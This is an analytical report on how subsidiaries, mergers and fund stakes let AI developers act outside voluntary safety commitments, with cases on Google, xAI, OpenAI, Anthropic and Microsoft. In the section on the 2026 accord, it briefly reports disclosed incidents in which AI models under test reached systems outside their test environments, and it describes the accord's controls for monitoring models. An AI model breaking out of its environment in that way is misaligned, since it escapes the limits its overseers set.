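# How Corporate Structure Lets AI Companies Route Around Their Voluntary Safety Commitments

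## What AI companies have promised, and which legal entity made the promise

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise about AI safety or use that no law required the company to make. Google made an early and well-known one on its own in 2018. Since 2023, governments have brokered joint commitments, and most of the leading developers have signed at least one. The promises range from testing new models before release to staying out of weapons work.

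It can be hard to tell which legal entity in a large AI business made a promise, because "Google" and "OpenAI" are brands that several companies share. Technology, money and staff move among those companies, and out to start-ups, investment funds and cloud resellers that may never have promised anything. A related firm can then do what readers thought a commitment ruled out, without breaking the commitment as written. How often that has happened must be settled case by case, starting with the text of each commitment and the name signed to it.

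### One business, several legal persons

The law treats a company as a person separate from the people and companies that own it. It makes its own contracts, holds its own property and owes its own debts. Britain's House of Lords established this rule in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot maker, had turned his business into a company and kept almost all the shares. When the company failed, the judges refused to hold him liable for its debts. Courts in the United States and elsewhere start from the same principle, with exceptions. Likewise, a promise made by a company is not automatically a promise made by its owner.

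An invented corporate group illustrates the vocabulary. Its top company, Alder Inc., owns all of Alder Labs, which trains AI models, and holds 70% of the votes in Alder Robotics. Alder Labs holds 10% of a start-up called Birch.

Alder Inc. is the parent of two subsidiaries, Alder Labs and Alder Robotics, and the three companies form a corporate group. They are all affiliates of one another, because a company's affiliates are the entities that control it, are controlled by it, or are controlled by the same entity. Birch is outside the group because 10% is a minority stake, which ordinarily brings no control.

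Control means the power to direct what an entity does, and votes are its most common source but not the only one. Founders sometimes keep control with a small stake because their shares carry extra votes. A contract can also give an investor with a 10% stake a veto over important decisions. Ownership percentages are therefore only a rough guide to who controls an entity.

A company's position in this diagram affects which other companies it can make promises for. Alder Inc. can promise on behalf of the whole group and make its subsidiaries comply, if the promise is worded to include them. Alder Labs can promise only for itself and whatever it controls, because it has no power over its parent or its sister company, Alder Robotics. Google is in the same position as Alder Labs. Its parent is Alphabet, which also owns the self-driving car company Waymo and other businesses. Meta and Microsoft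 are the top companies of their groups, like Alder Inc.

### The commitments that governments brokered

Four joint commitments matter most for what follows.

| Date | Commitment | Names on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments, second group | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
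| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

Most of the listed names are trade names. Alphabet appears on none of the lists. Throughout this period, "OpenAI" has referred to both a non-profit and the commercial companies beneath it, so the name alone does not show which of them made the promise. Samsung Electronics is an exception because it is a specific company within a much larger conglomerate.

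The text that the second group of companies accepted in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. Companies would:

- have their models attacked by internal and external testers, a practice called red-teaming, to find dangerous behaviour;
- share information about risks with other companies and governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model;
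- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The document names no signatories and doesn't mention subsidiaries, affiliates or commercial partners. It comes closest in a sentence recognising that actors have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, but it doesn't assign those responsibilities to anyone. Red-teaming and information-sharing must be consistent with "contractual obligations", so a confidentiality term in a partnership agreement could narrow what a company shares without breaching the commitment.

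### What the September 2023 scope clause leaves out

A commitment's scope clause defines which entities, models and activities it covers. Under the single-sentence scope clause of September 2023, promises that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The July version had instead used the industry frontier as its threshold, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples. The September wording was stricter for a company well behind the leaders, because its next model might be more powerful than its previous ones but less powerful than GPT-4.

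The limit applies to five of the eight promises: red-teaming, protection of weights, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarking and public reports. The other three, which cover information-sharing, research on societal risks and work on great social challenges, have no such limit. The limit therefore applies mostly to promises that require a company to do something to a specific product.

Suppose a signatory's best model in September 2023 scores 100 on an agreed scale of overall power. The company then releases model B at 120, model C at 110 and model D at 130. If "current" means the day of signing, the promises cover all three, but if "current" is updated with each release, they exclude C, because B is by then the company's best model. The text does not make clear which reading is right. Either way, the promises exclude every model already on sale in September 2023 and any later model that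 scores below 100, including a cheap small model that millions of people use.

The word "overall" also narrows the clause. A model tuned for biology might score 90 in general and far exceed its predecessors at designing pathogens, yet the clause would not cover it, even though biological risk is first on the document's list of things to test for. The clause also excludes systems that are not generative, such as face recognition.

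The drafters did not specify whether "the company" means only the signatory or its whole corporate group. In the earlier example, Alder Labs might sign when its best model stands at 100 and its sister company, Alder Robotics, has one at 120. If "the company" means only Alder Labs, the commitment covers a new Alder Labs model at 110 but will never cover anything Alder Robotics builds. If it means the whole group, the threshold rises to 120, so the commitment covers the next Alder Robotics model, at 130, but not the new Alder Labs model.

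The red-teaming promise applies to "major" public releases, and the reporting promise to "significant" ones. A model that a company uses only in-house, or supplies privately to one customer, arguably never triggers either promise. The end date in the White House text is also loose, since companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

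### Seoul, May 2024

At a summit co-hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for testing their most capable models and limiting the risks, by the next summit in France. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it. The organisations also went further than any promise in the 2023 documents by agreeing to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep it below the threshold.

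The Seoul text applies only to frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This returns to the July 2023 approach of comparing models with those across the industry. It excludes specialised models and probably most of what a trailing developer makes. The text refers to "organisations" and their models without defining what counts as part of an organisation, and it has no terms for subsidiaries or affiliates. A developer could write a wider scope into its own framework, because the commitments leave the drafting to each signatory.

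### The White House accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the newest of the joint commitments on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, including a page of signatures. It is known as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses the administration's preferred term for AI, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

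The accord was written largely by people from the industry it covers. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) compiles reporting that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord and circulated it before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the wording. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed earlier commitments in July 2023 and in Seoul, and both sell other developers' models through their clouds.

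The accord sets out four layers of control, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* printed much of the wording. Companies are to "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks independently. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The concern about hacking was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments, as Mascellino noted. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed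 accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the four steps or had promised them before.

Two months later, after a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

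The accord describes its controls in more detail than it describes who is bound by them. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length, but the extracts don't mention subsidiaries or affiliates, and the only partner they mention is the auditor. They include the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is sensible for a single firm but gives no guidance on technology that a company licenses to someone else, or on a developer in which it only holds shares.

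Elon Musk signed the commitment as the head of xAI, which Rugaber and colleagues described as already part of SpaceX. By December the White House was listing SpaceX, but not xAI, among the companies it had met, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The published dates don't show whether SpaceX as a whole has taken on the commitment or is answering only for the models of its AI business. The first would widen the commitment, because it would now apply to the group's parent company, while the second would change little.

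Google's case is similarly unclear. Sundar Pichai, who signed for Google, is also chief executive of Alphabet. Outside shareholders elect independent directors to Alphabet's board, so the oversight committee would naturally belong there, but Alphabet's name is not on the accord.

### A promise Google wrote for itself

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI Principles in June 2018, after employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles, which no government brokered, set out seven objectives and listed applications for which Google would "not design or deploy AI". The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance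 violating internationally accepted norms". Google deleted the list in 2025.

While they were in force, these commitments were firmer than most of those governments later obtained. They covered AI of any size or power, not only frontier models. But they applied only to what Google itself designed or deployed, so Google could invest in a weapons maker without breaking them. The weapons commitment did not cover military logistics systems, because their principal purpose is not to cause injury. The surveillance commitment did not specify which norms counted, so it allowed any surveillance that Google judged to comply with them.

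The document also listed factors that Google would weigh in judging a potentially harmful use. One was whether Google was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom. On this factor, a cloud contract for standard software differed from a custom targeting system. The promise was in Google's name, and the text did not extend it to Alphabet's other companies.

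### Breaking, rewriting and routing around

Suppose Alder Labs has promised on its website not to build AI for weapons. If it builds a targeting system anyway, it has broken the promise. If it deletes the promise before building the system, it has withdrawn the promise, which some people will think just as bad, though anyone who compares the two versions of the website can see the change. Alder Labs routes around the promise if it leaves the sentence in place and builds nothing for weapons itself, while its affiliate Alder Robotics uses the Alder Labs model to build the targeting system.

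In this report, a company routes around a commitment when the conduct happens in a legal entity that the commitment does not cover, whether or not anyone intended this. Groups set up subsidiaries for reasons of tax, liability, regulation or history, and the structure often exists before the promise does. Evidence that executives chose a structure to escape a commitment would make a case more serious, but that would need to be proved separately. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as that the promise was always narrow and the public read too much into it.

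Sorting a case into one of these categories takes four questions.

1. **Who promised?** The answer should be a legal entity and its place in the group, since a brand name leaves open whether the parent and sister companies are included.
2. **What conduct does the promise cover?** Training, deploying, selling, licensing and investing are different acts, and a promise about one of them may be silent on the rest.
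3. **Which models does it cover?** A threshold can exclude a model that the same company built, and the word "their" can exclude one that it merely sells.
4. **For how long?** Some commitments name an event that ends them. Google's principles named none, but they did declare a willingness to adapt the approach over time, which gave readers in 2018 some notice that the list might change.

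## Subsidiaries, parent companies and mergers

A subsidiary's promise does not bind its parent or sister companies, so a model can move outside the promise's coverage while staying in the same corporate group. Suppose Alder Labs publishes a pledge: "We will not supply our models for use in weapons." Its parent, Alder Inc., and its sister company, Alder Robotics, publish no pledge, and Alder Robotics wants to use an Alder Labs model to steer an armed drone. The group could get the model into the drone in four steps.

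1. Alder Inc., which appoints the directors of Alder Labs, tells them to license the model to Alder Inc. for general use.
2. Alder Labs signs the licence, which doesn't mention weapons.
3. Alder Inc. passes the model to Alder Robotics, and Alder Labs lends some engineers to adapt it.
4. Alder Robotics sells the drone under its own name.

Alder Inc. and Alder Robotics haven't broken a promise, because neither company made one. Alder Labs is in a weaker position, especially if its directors knew about the drone when they signed, but it can argue that it supplied a general-purpose model to its parent and had no say in how the model was used. A pledge to license models only to companies that accept the same restriction would have removed that excuse, as would a pledge by Alder Inc. on behalf of every company it controls.

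The sale of a company raises a similar problem, and the result depends on the form of the deal. If a buyer called Cedar purchases the shares of Alder Labs, the pledge stays on the Alder Labs website, but Cedar itself has promised nothing and can appoint directors who will delete the pledge. If Cedar purchases only the model weights and the code, the pledge stays with Alder Labs, which no longer has a model.

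In a full merger, Alder Labs ceases to exist and Cedar inherits its debts and contracts by law. An unenforceable public pledge is neither a debt nor a contract, so it survives only if Cedar adopts it or has agreed to a successor clause. Buyers often merge the target into a newly created subsidiary instead, so that the target's debts and any old promises stay with the subsidiary rather than the buyer.

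### Who "we" is in the safety frameworks

These gaps matter less if a developer's commitment covers its whole corporate group. The Seoul text left each signatory to decide this in its own frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve such frameworks. Its nine headings range from capability thresholds to procedures for updates, but none covers which companies a framework binds.

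The table covers eight developers. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI rely only on METR's extracts and summaries from December 2025. METR chose those passages to illustrate thresholds and safeguards, so if they don't mention a provision, that is weak evidence that the full framework lacks it.

| Framework | Who "we" is | Affiliates named | Models built or sold elsewhere in the group |
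| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic | None | Silent; risk reports cover "Anthropic's models and actions" |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI, with no legal entity specified | None in the main text | Silent in the main text, which covers frontier models "we plan to deploy externally" and some internal systems |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | OpenAI OpCo LLC for California law, OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code | Those two, and the OpenAI Foundation as an overseer | Silent; covers models that OpenAI has deployed |
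| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) | Google | None in the scope section | Scope section silent |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | "We" | None in the extracts | Extracts silent |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | "We" | None in the extracts | Extracts silent |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | Amazon | None in the extracts | Safeguards apply to "an Amazon frontier model" |
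| Nvidia, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* | Nvidia | None in the summary | Summary silent |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | xAI | None in the extracts | Thresholds concern xAI's own models |

A framework that does not mention other companies in the same corporate group may still cover them. A parent company that writes "we" may well mean everything it owns. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are all at the top of their groups, so a framework in the company's name could cover every subsidiary without naming any. The omission is more serious when the company that wrote the framework has a parent, as Google and xAI do.

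OpenAI publishes two frameworks, and the one it wrote to satisfy regulators is more exact about legal entities. This *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, so a regulator can tell which company to pursue. It also assigns the Irish subsidiary's directors to oversee risk for EU purposes.

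OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's approach, including practices the law does not require, and its main text refers simply to "OpenAI". When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

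Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it uses for legal compliance. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework for California is much less detailed than the voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. The article presents findings from The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules. If this is right, Anthropic's more detailed promises have no legal force.

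Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a check that could catch the licence in the Alder example. A designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must review major contracts, "e.g., deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy. The word "actions" in the scope of its risk reports might also cover handing a model to another company. But because the policy concerns catastrophic risks, a contract for an ordinary weapon could pass the contract review.

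Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to reduce the risk of misuse before externally deploying a model capable enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, but this condition does not apply to internal deployment. Alphabet owns both Google and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. If Google treated a transfer to Isomorphic as internal, it could hand over a model capable of helping with biological weapons before reducing the risk of misuse. The scope section also leaves open whether the framework would cover a model that Isomorphic trained itself.

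OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. The clause does not require the other developer to be outside OpenAI's corporate group. If the group included a second AI laboratory, a careless release by that laboratory could therefore let OpenAI loosen its own safeguards. OpenAI limits the damage by promising to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, to stay more protective than the other developer and not to increase the overall risk meaningfully. This is a weakness in the drafting, and nothing here implies that OpenAI has exploited it.

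### DeepMind and Google

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, later said in interviews that the terms of the sale ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Press reports at the time also described an agreement to set up an ethics board. The companies have not published the contract, so outsiders know of the military condition only from such accounts.

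Whether Google could route around its promise depends on the missing wording. If Google promised that no part of the company would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, its cloud division would break the promise by selling that technology to an army. If Google promised only that DeepMind would not have to work on military projects, the same sale would get around the promise without breaking it. Enforcement is also uncertain. The founders might have rights under the contract as sellers, but DeepMind became a subsidiary whose directors answered to Google.

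Later reorganisations made the condition harder to apply, because DeepMind's technology was fairly distinct in 2014 but is now hard to separate from Google's. When Google created Alphabet as its parent in 2015, DeepMind became a sister company of Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving the laboratory a more independent legal structure. In 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another research group, to form Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, now lists the laboratory as part of Google. The laboratory's Gemini models are Google's main AI product, and Google's cloud division sells them to outside customers.

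Some of DeepMind's staff thought the old boundary had failed. Time magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the workforce, had signed a letter that May raising concerns about Google's contracts with military organisations. They asked managers to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military access to DeepMind technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. The letter linked to reporting on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

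Google replied that it followed its AI Principles when it supplied AI to customers. It said that Nimbus served government ministries on its commercial cloud and was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Google based this answer on its 2018 principles and customer terms, which did not explain how it now understood the 2014 condition. The letter showed that staff wanted an investigation, but not that any military had used a DeepMind model.

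The evidence therefore does not prove a breach, but it does show how a promise can lose its practical meaning as the company it protected is absorbed, even if nobody formally withdraws it. Google then removed the public weapons pledge in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Since then, customers who object to military sales have had no general promise from Google to cite.

The transfer of DeepMind's health unit is better documented. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began sharing the records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, which was developing an app called Streams to warn doctors of kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospitals had broken the law in how they shared them. DeepMind had by then assured the public that it would never link the data with Google accounts, products or services.

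In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The privacy scholar Julia Powles accused it of breaking its word. DeepMind answered that the move did not change the hospitals' control of the data. Most of the hospital trusts involved signed new agreements with Google the following year, but Yeovil District Hospital did not.

Read literally, the assurance survived, because it barred linking patient records with Google's products and moving the Streams team to Google did not link them. But many people had been reassured that a separate company held the records, and that separation ended when Streams became a Google service. The move also ended the work of a panel of independent reviewers that DeepMind had appointed to scrutinise the unit.

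The hospitals were parties to contracts, so Google needed new agreements with them, and any hospital could decline. An assurance on a website gave patients no similar right to refuse.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is an example of what can happen to commitments when the signatory's ownership keeps changing. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 and the next month became a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose as well as profit. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024, the same month it signed the Seoul commitments. Because it continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025, the public still had reason to think its charter contained that duty.

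In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in exchange for shares. By then xAI had published a draft safety framework, which Gallagher described as largely placeholders. It published a fuller version in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. METR's extracts from the framework refer to xAI and "its AI models". On an ordinary reading, that wording covers xAI's chatbot Grok when people use it inside X, because xAI built the model. It would not obviously cover a separate model that X's own engineers trained, and X had made none of these commitments itself.

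SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then acquired xAI in February 2026. In the earlier X deal, xAI, which had made the promises, was the buyer, and a promise made at the top could have covered the social network. The promises now belong to a subsidiary of SpaceX, which has its own engineers and sells services to the American military.

If xAI continues as a subsidiary after the deal and releases a new model in its own name, its Seoul commitments and its framework apply as before. If SpaceX trains and releases the model itself, neither document clearly covers it, even if former xAI staff do the work on the same computers. Ordinary integration, such as moving staff onto one payroll, could lead to the second case.

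The September 2026 accord does not settle whether xAI's earlier commitments apply to SpaceX. Musk signed as the head of xAI, while the White House's December list named SpaceX. Even if SpaceX has accepted the accord for its whole group, the accord does not include the promise made in Seoul to hold back a model that remains too dangerous. The safest conclusion is that the earlier commitments still apply to xAI, and apply to SpaceX only if it has adopted them separately.

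There were commercial reasons for both deals. Musk presented the purchase of X as a way to combine data, computing power and distribution, and the SpaceX deal as a step towards data centres in orbit. He did not need either deal to escape a safety commitment, since xAI could rewrite its own framework at any time. The case is therefore better evidence of how commitments get lost in a reorganisation than of a deliberate attempt to drop them.

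The change of parent could even strengthen oversight. A board committee at SpaceX would sit above both xAI and the rest of the business, so it could keep overseeing a model that moved from one company to another. A committee at xAI could not give orders to SpaceX, and SpaceX could replace the committee's members. Two law professors, Fan and Nguyen (2025), argue in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that corporate law should require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. For a start-up inside a larger group, such a rule would also have to specify which company's board needs the committee.

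### Structures meant to protect safety

Corporate groups form separate companies for ordinary reasons such as tax and liability, but some AI developers have also built unusual structures to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

The Future of Life Institute reported that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, after a reorganisation in October 2025. The Foundation also held shares in the company worth about $130 billion. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices at "all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group", which avoids the problem of a safety body that can oversee only one subsidiary.

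Oversight of several companies does not necessarily include power over their decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee provides oversight. OpenAI also presents material changes to its governance framework to the committee "for oversight", which does not clearly give the committee a veto. These provisions do not fully define the committee's powers, because OpenAI has also given undertakings to state attorneys general. Whatever those powers are, the Foundation controls only the companies in the group and cannot direct an investor or a customer that holds a copy of the technology.

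Events in November 2023 tested this limit. The non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. As Fan and Nguyen recount, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced within days that Altman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow him and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs at "this new subsidiary". Altman returned on 22 November under a reconstituted board.

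The board could legally remove the chief executive, but it could not stop the staff from leaving for a company it did not control. If they had left, OpenAI's charter and safety bodies would not have moved with them. The signatories complained about the board's competence and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast, but it would be wrong to treat their letter as a vote against safety. Their threat to leave would have put pressure on the board whatever the dispute was about.

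Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five members have no financial stake in the company, and they gain the power to choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Because they act through Anthropic's board, their influence can extend to any subsidiary Anthropic controls. The Trust is also entitled to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. But the Future of Life Institute notes that a failsafe lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement.

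The company has recently given the Trust a larger role in its safety policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) recorded that from April the Trust could request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic now also needs the Trust's approval if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add little to dangers that other developers already create. In ordinary cases, however, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report, and the Trust learns of it afterwards. The board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

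These powers would matter most if another company tried to buy Anthropic. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs the approval of the target's board, so directors chosen by the Trust could insist that a buyer accept the safety policy. They would have much less control over a business that licensed Anthropic's models without buying the company. They also could not bind a buyer after the sale unless it had promised in the contract to follow the policy.

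## Venture funds and minority stakes

A company can also profit from work that its own principles rule out if it owns part of another company that does the work. Suppose Alder Labs, which has pledged not to build AI for weapons, paid $5 million for 10% of the start-up Birch. Birch wins a contract to write targeting software, and a defence company then buys Birch for $500 million. If later investors haven't diluted the stake, Alder Labs collects $50 million without having built anything for weapons.

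With only a 10% stake, Alder Labs probably couldn't have stopped the contract. A minority investor's influence usually comes from rights it negotiates when it invests, such as a board seat or regular financial reports, and from the start-up's hope of raising more money later.

Whether the pledge covers the investment depends on what Alder Labs contributes. Alder Labs isn't building anything if it only provides money, but if it lends Birch an engineer who writes part of the targeting software, one of its own employees is building AI for weapons. Lending training data is harder to classify, because the data may have many uses besides targeting.

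Large companies often invest through an arm organised as a venture fund. Limited partners supply most of the money, and a management company chooses the investments and keeps part of the profit. A corporation that owns the management company can decide what the fund buys. If it is only a limited partner, it normally can't, but it can set conditions before committing its money.

### Gradient Ventures and GV

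Google launched Gradient Ventures, a fund for young AI companies, in July 2017. In its launch post, *Introducing Gradient Ventures*, Google offered start-ups capital, AI bootcamps and "dedicated access to experts" in return for a minority stake. Fortune (2017) listed Cogniac and CAPE among the fund's first four investments.

Two years later The Intercept, an American news site, reported on the two companies' work. Cogniac supplied the US Army with software for analysing drone images quickly, and a trade publication had described how it was used in combat exercises to identify enemy fighters. Cogniac also analysed border camera footage for a sheriff's office in Arizona. CAPE sold software that let police fly drones remotely. Police in Chula Vista, California, used it to respond to emergency calls, and CAPE said the software had contributed to 21 arrests.

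The most serious allegation came from Google employees, who showed The Intercept internal emails stating that every company Gradient backed "will be able to access vast swaths of training data" Google had accumulated. Senior Google engineers would also rotate into the start-ups. The employees believed this got around Google's commitment to vet and disclose military and police uses of its AI.

A Google spokesperson replied that Gradient took minority stakes of $1 million to $10 million in companies and stayed out of their daily operations. Some start-ups could consult Google employees on subjects ranging from machine learning to website design, and the data tools they routinely received were publicly available. Cogniac did not "currently" have a Google engineer. The spokesperson added that Gradient "adheres to Google's AI Principles when making investments".

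The emails described what Gradient offered to all its companies, so they don't prove that Cogniac or CAPE received private Google data or an engineer's help. Google's reply doesn't rule this out, since Cogniac could have had an engineer earlier and the statement about engineers did not cover CAPE. The two accounts of the data also conflict. Without records of what each start-up received, the case shows that Google financed military and police work, but not that it supplied engineers or data for that work.

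Google might not have broken its 2018 pledge even with an engineer at Cogniac, because software that interprets drone images does not clearly fall under the pledge's bans on weapons and surveillance. Google had also said openly that it would keep working with the military in areas like search and rescue. The employees' complaint about vetting and disclosure was therefore stronger than a claim that Google had broken the weapons pledge.

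Gradient had invested in both Cogniac and CAPE by July 2017, eleven months before Google published its principles, so Google can't have made the investments to escape them. It did choose to keep the stakes afterwards. The spokesperson's assurance covered the moment of investing, which in these two cases came too early for the principles to apply. But the assurance did in effect extend the principles from Google's own work to the fund's new investments.

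Google has since reduced its control over Gradient. Garfinkle (2026), in *The Google-backed AI investors nobody took seriously in 2017*, reported that the fund raised $220 million in 2026, partly from outside investors for the first time, and that its partners now own the management company. Google remains a limited partner. Gradient calls itself "fully independent" in *Ten years of AI investing, and just getting started*. A Google promise covering "every fund we control" would have applied to Gradient in 2019 but probably would not apply now, even if Gradient bought the same kinds of company.

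GV, which began in 2009 as Google Ventures, manages more than $10 billion and has Alphabet as its only limited partner. It describes itself as a "non-strategic" investor that makes decisions independently of Alphabet, and it is free to back Google's direct competitors. The case for applying Google's 2018 principles to GV was therefore weaker than for Gradient, which the spokesperson had described as a fund "within Google".

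If a GV company did work that Google had ruled out, Alphabet would share in the profit, though it could say that it had not chosen the investment. Alphabet could set exclusions before committing more money to GV, as pension funds often do when they invest in venture funds. GV also offers to connect its start-ups with technology and staff at Google and other Alphabet companies, and its independence in choosing investments doesn't determine what help the start-ups receive afterwards.

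### Microsoft's condition for AnyVision

In June 2019 Microsoft's venture fund, M12, invested in AnyVision, an Israeli start-up that sold facial recognition software, and Microsoft tried to make the start-up follow Microsoft's principles. M12 and two other firms together invested $31 million, so M12's own share was smaller. Globes' *Facial recognition co AnyVision raises $31m* shows that other investors had already supplied $43 million in the same funding round. Some accounts, including Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy*, mistakenly give the round's $74 million total as Microsoft's investment.

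Six months earlier Microsoft had published six principles for facial recognition, including a promise not to deploy the technology where it believed this would endanger democratic freedoms. Like Google's pledge, this promise covered only Microsoft's own conduct, so M12 extended it by agreement. The fund said in *Response from Microsoft* (2019) that AnyVision had agreed to comply with the principles as part of the investment. AnyVision's founders had delayed announcing the deal by several weeks while they checked their policies against Microsoft's standards, according to The Star's *Surveillance startup wins Microsoft backing as a ‘tool for good’* (2019).

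That October, Solon (2019) cited five sources familiar with the matter in the NBC News report *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?*, which said that AnyVision's software powered a secret military surveillance project throughout the West Bank. AnyVision had acknowledged a project to scan faces at 27 checkpoints where Palestinians cross into Israel, but it denied involvement in any other. Microsoft had secured the right to audit AnyVision but would not explain how it had verified the company's compliance before investing.

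Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, and the former US attorney general Eric Holder led its team. According to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank*, the lawyers interviewed employees and outsiders, examined company records and technical specifications, watched product demonstrations and visited AnyVision's premises. They reported in March 2020 that they could not substantiate a breach of the pledge. M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) also reports their finding that the available evidence demonstrated that the technology did not power the alleged programme and never had.

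The auditors examined more of AnyVision's records than the journalists could, so their finding deserves considerable weight, although Microsoft had chosen them and the public saw only a summary. They also confirmed that AnyVision's software was used at the checkpoints, so clearing the company meant treating that use as compatible with the pledge. AnyVision compared the checkpoints to airport border control, while Palestinian campaigners told NBC that face scanning there helped to sustain the occupation. An audit could not settle that disagreement because it was about what Microsoft's principles should forbid.

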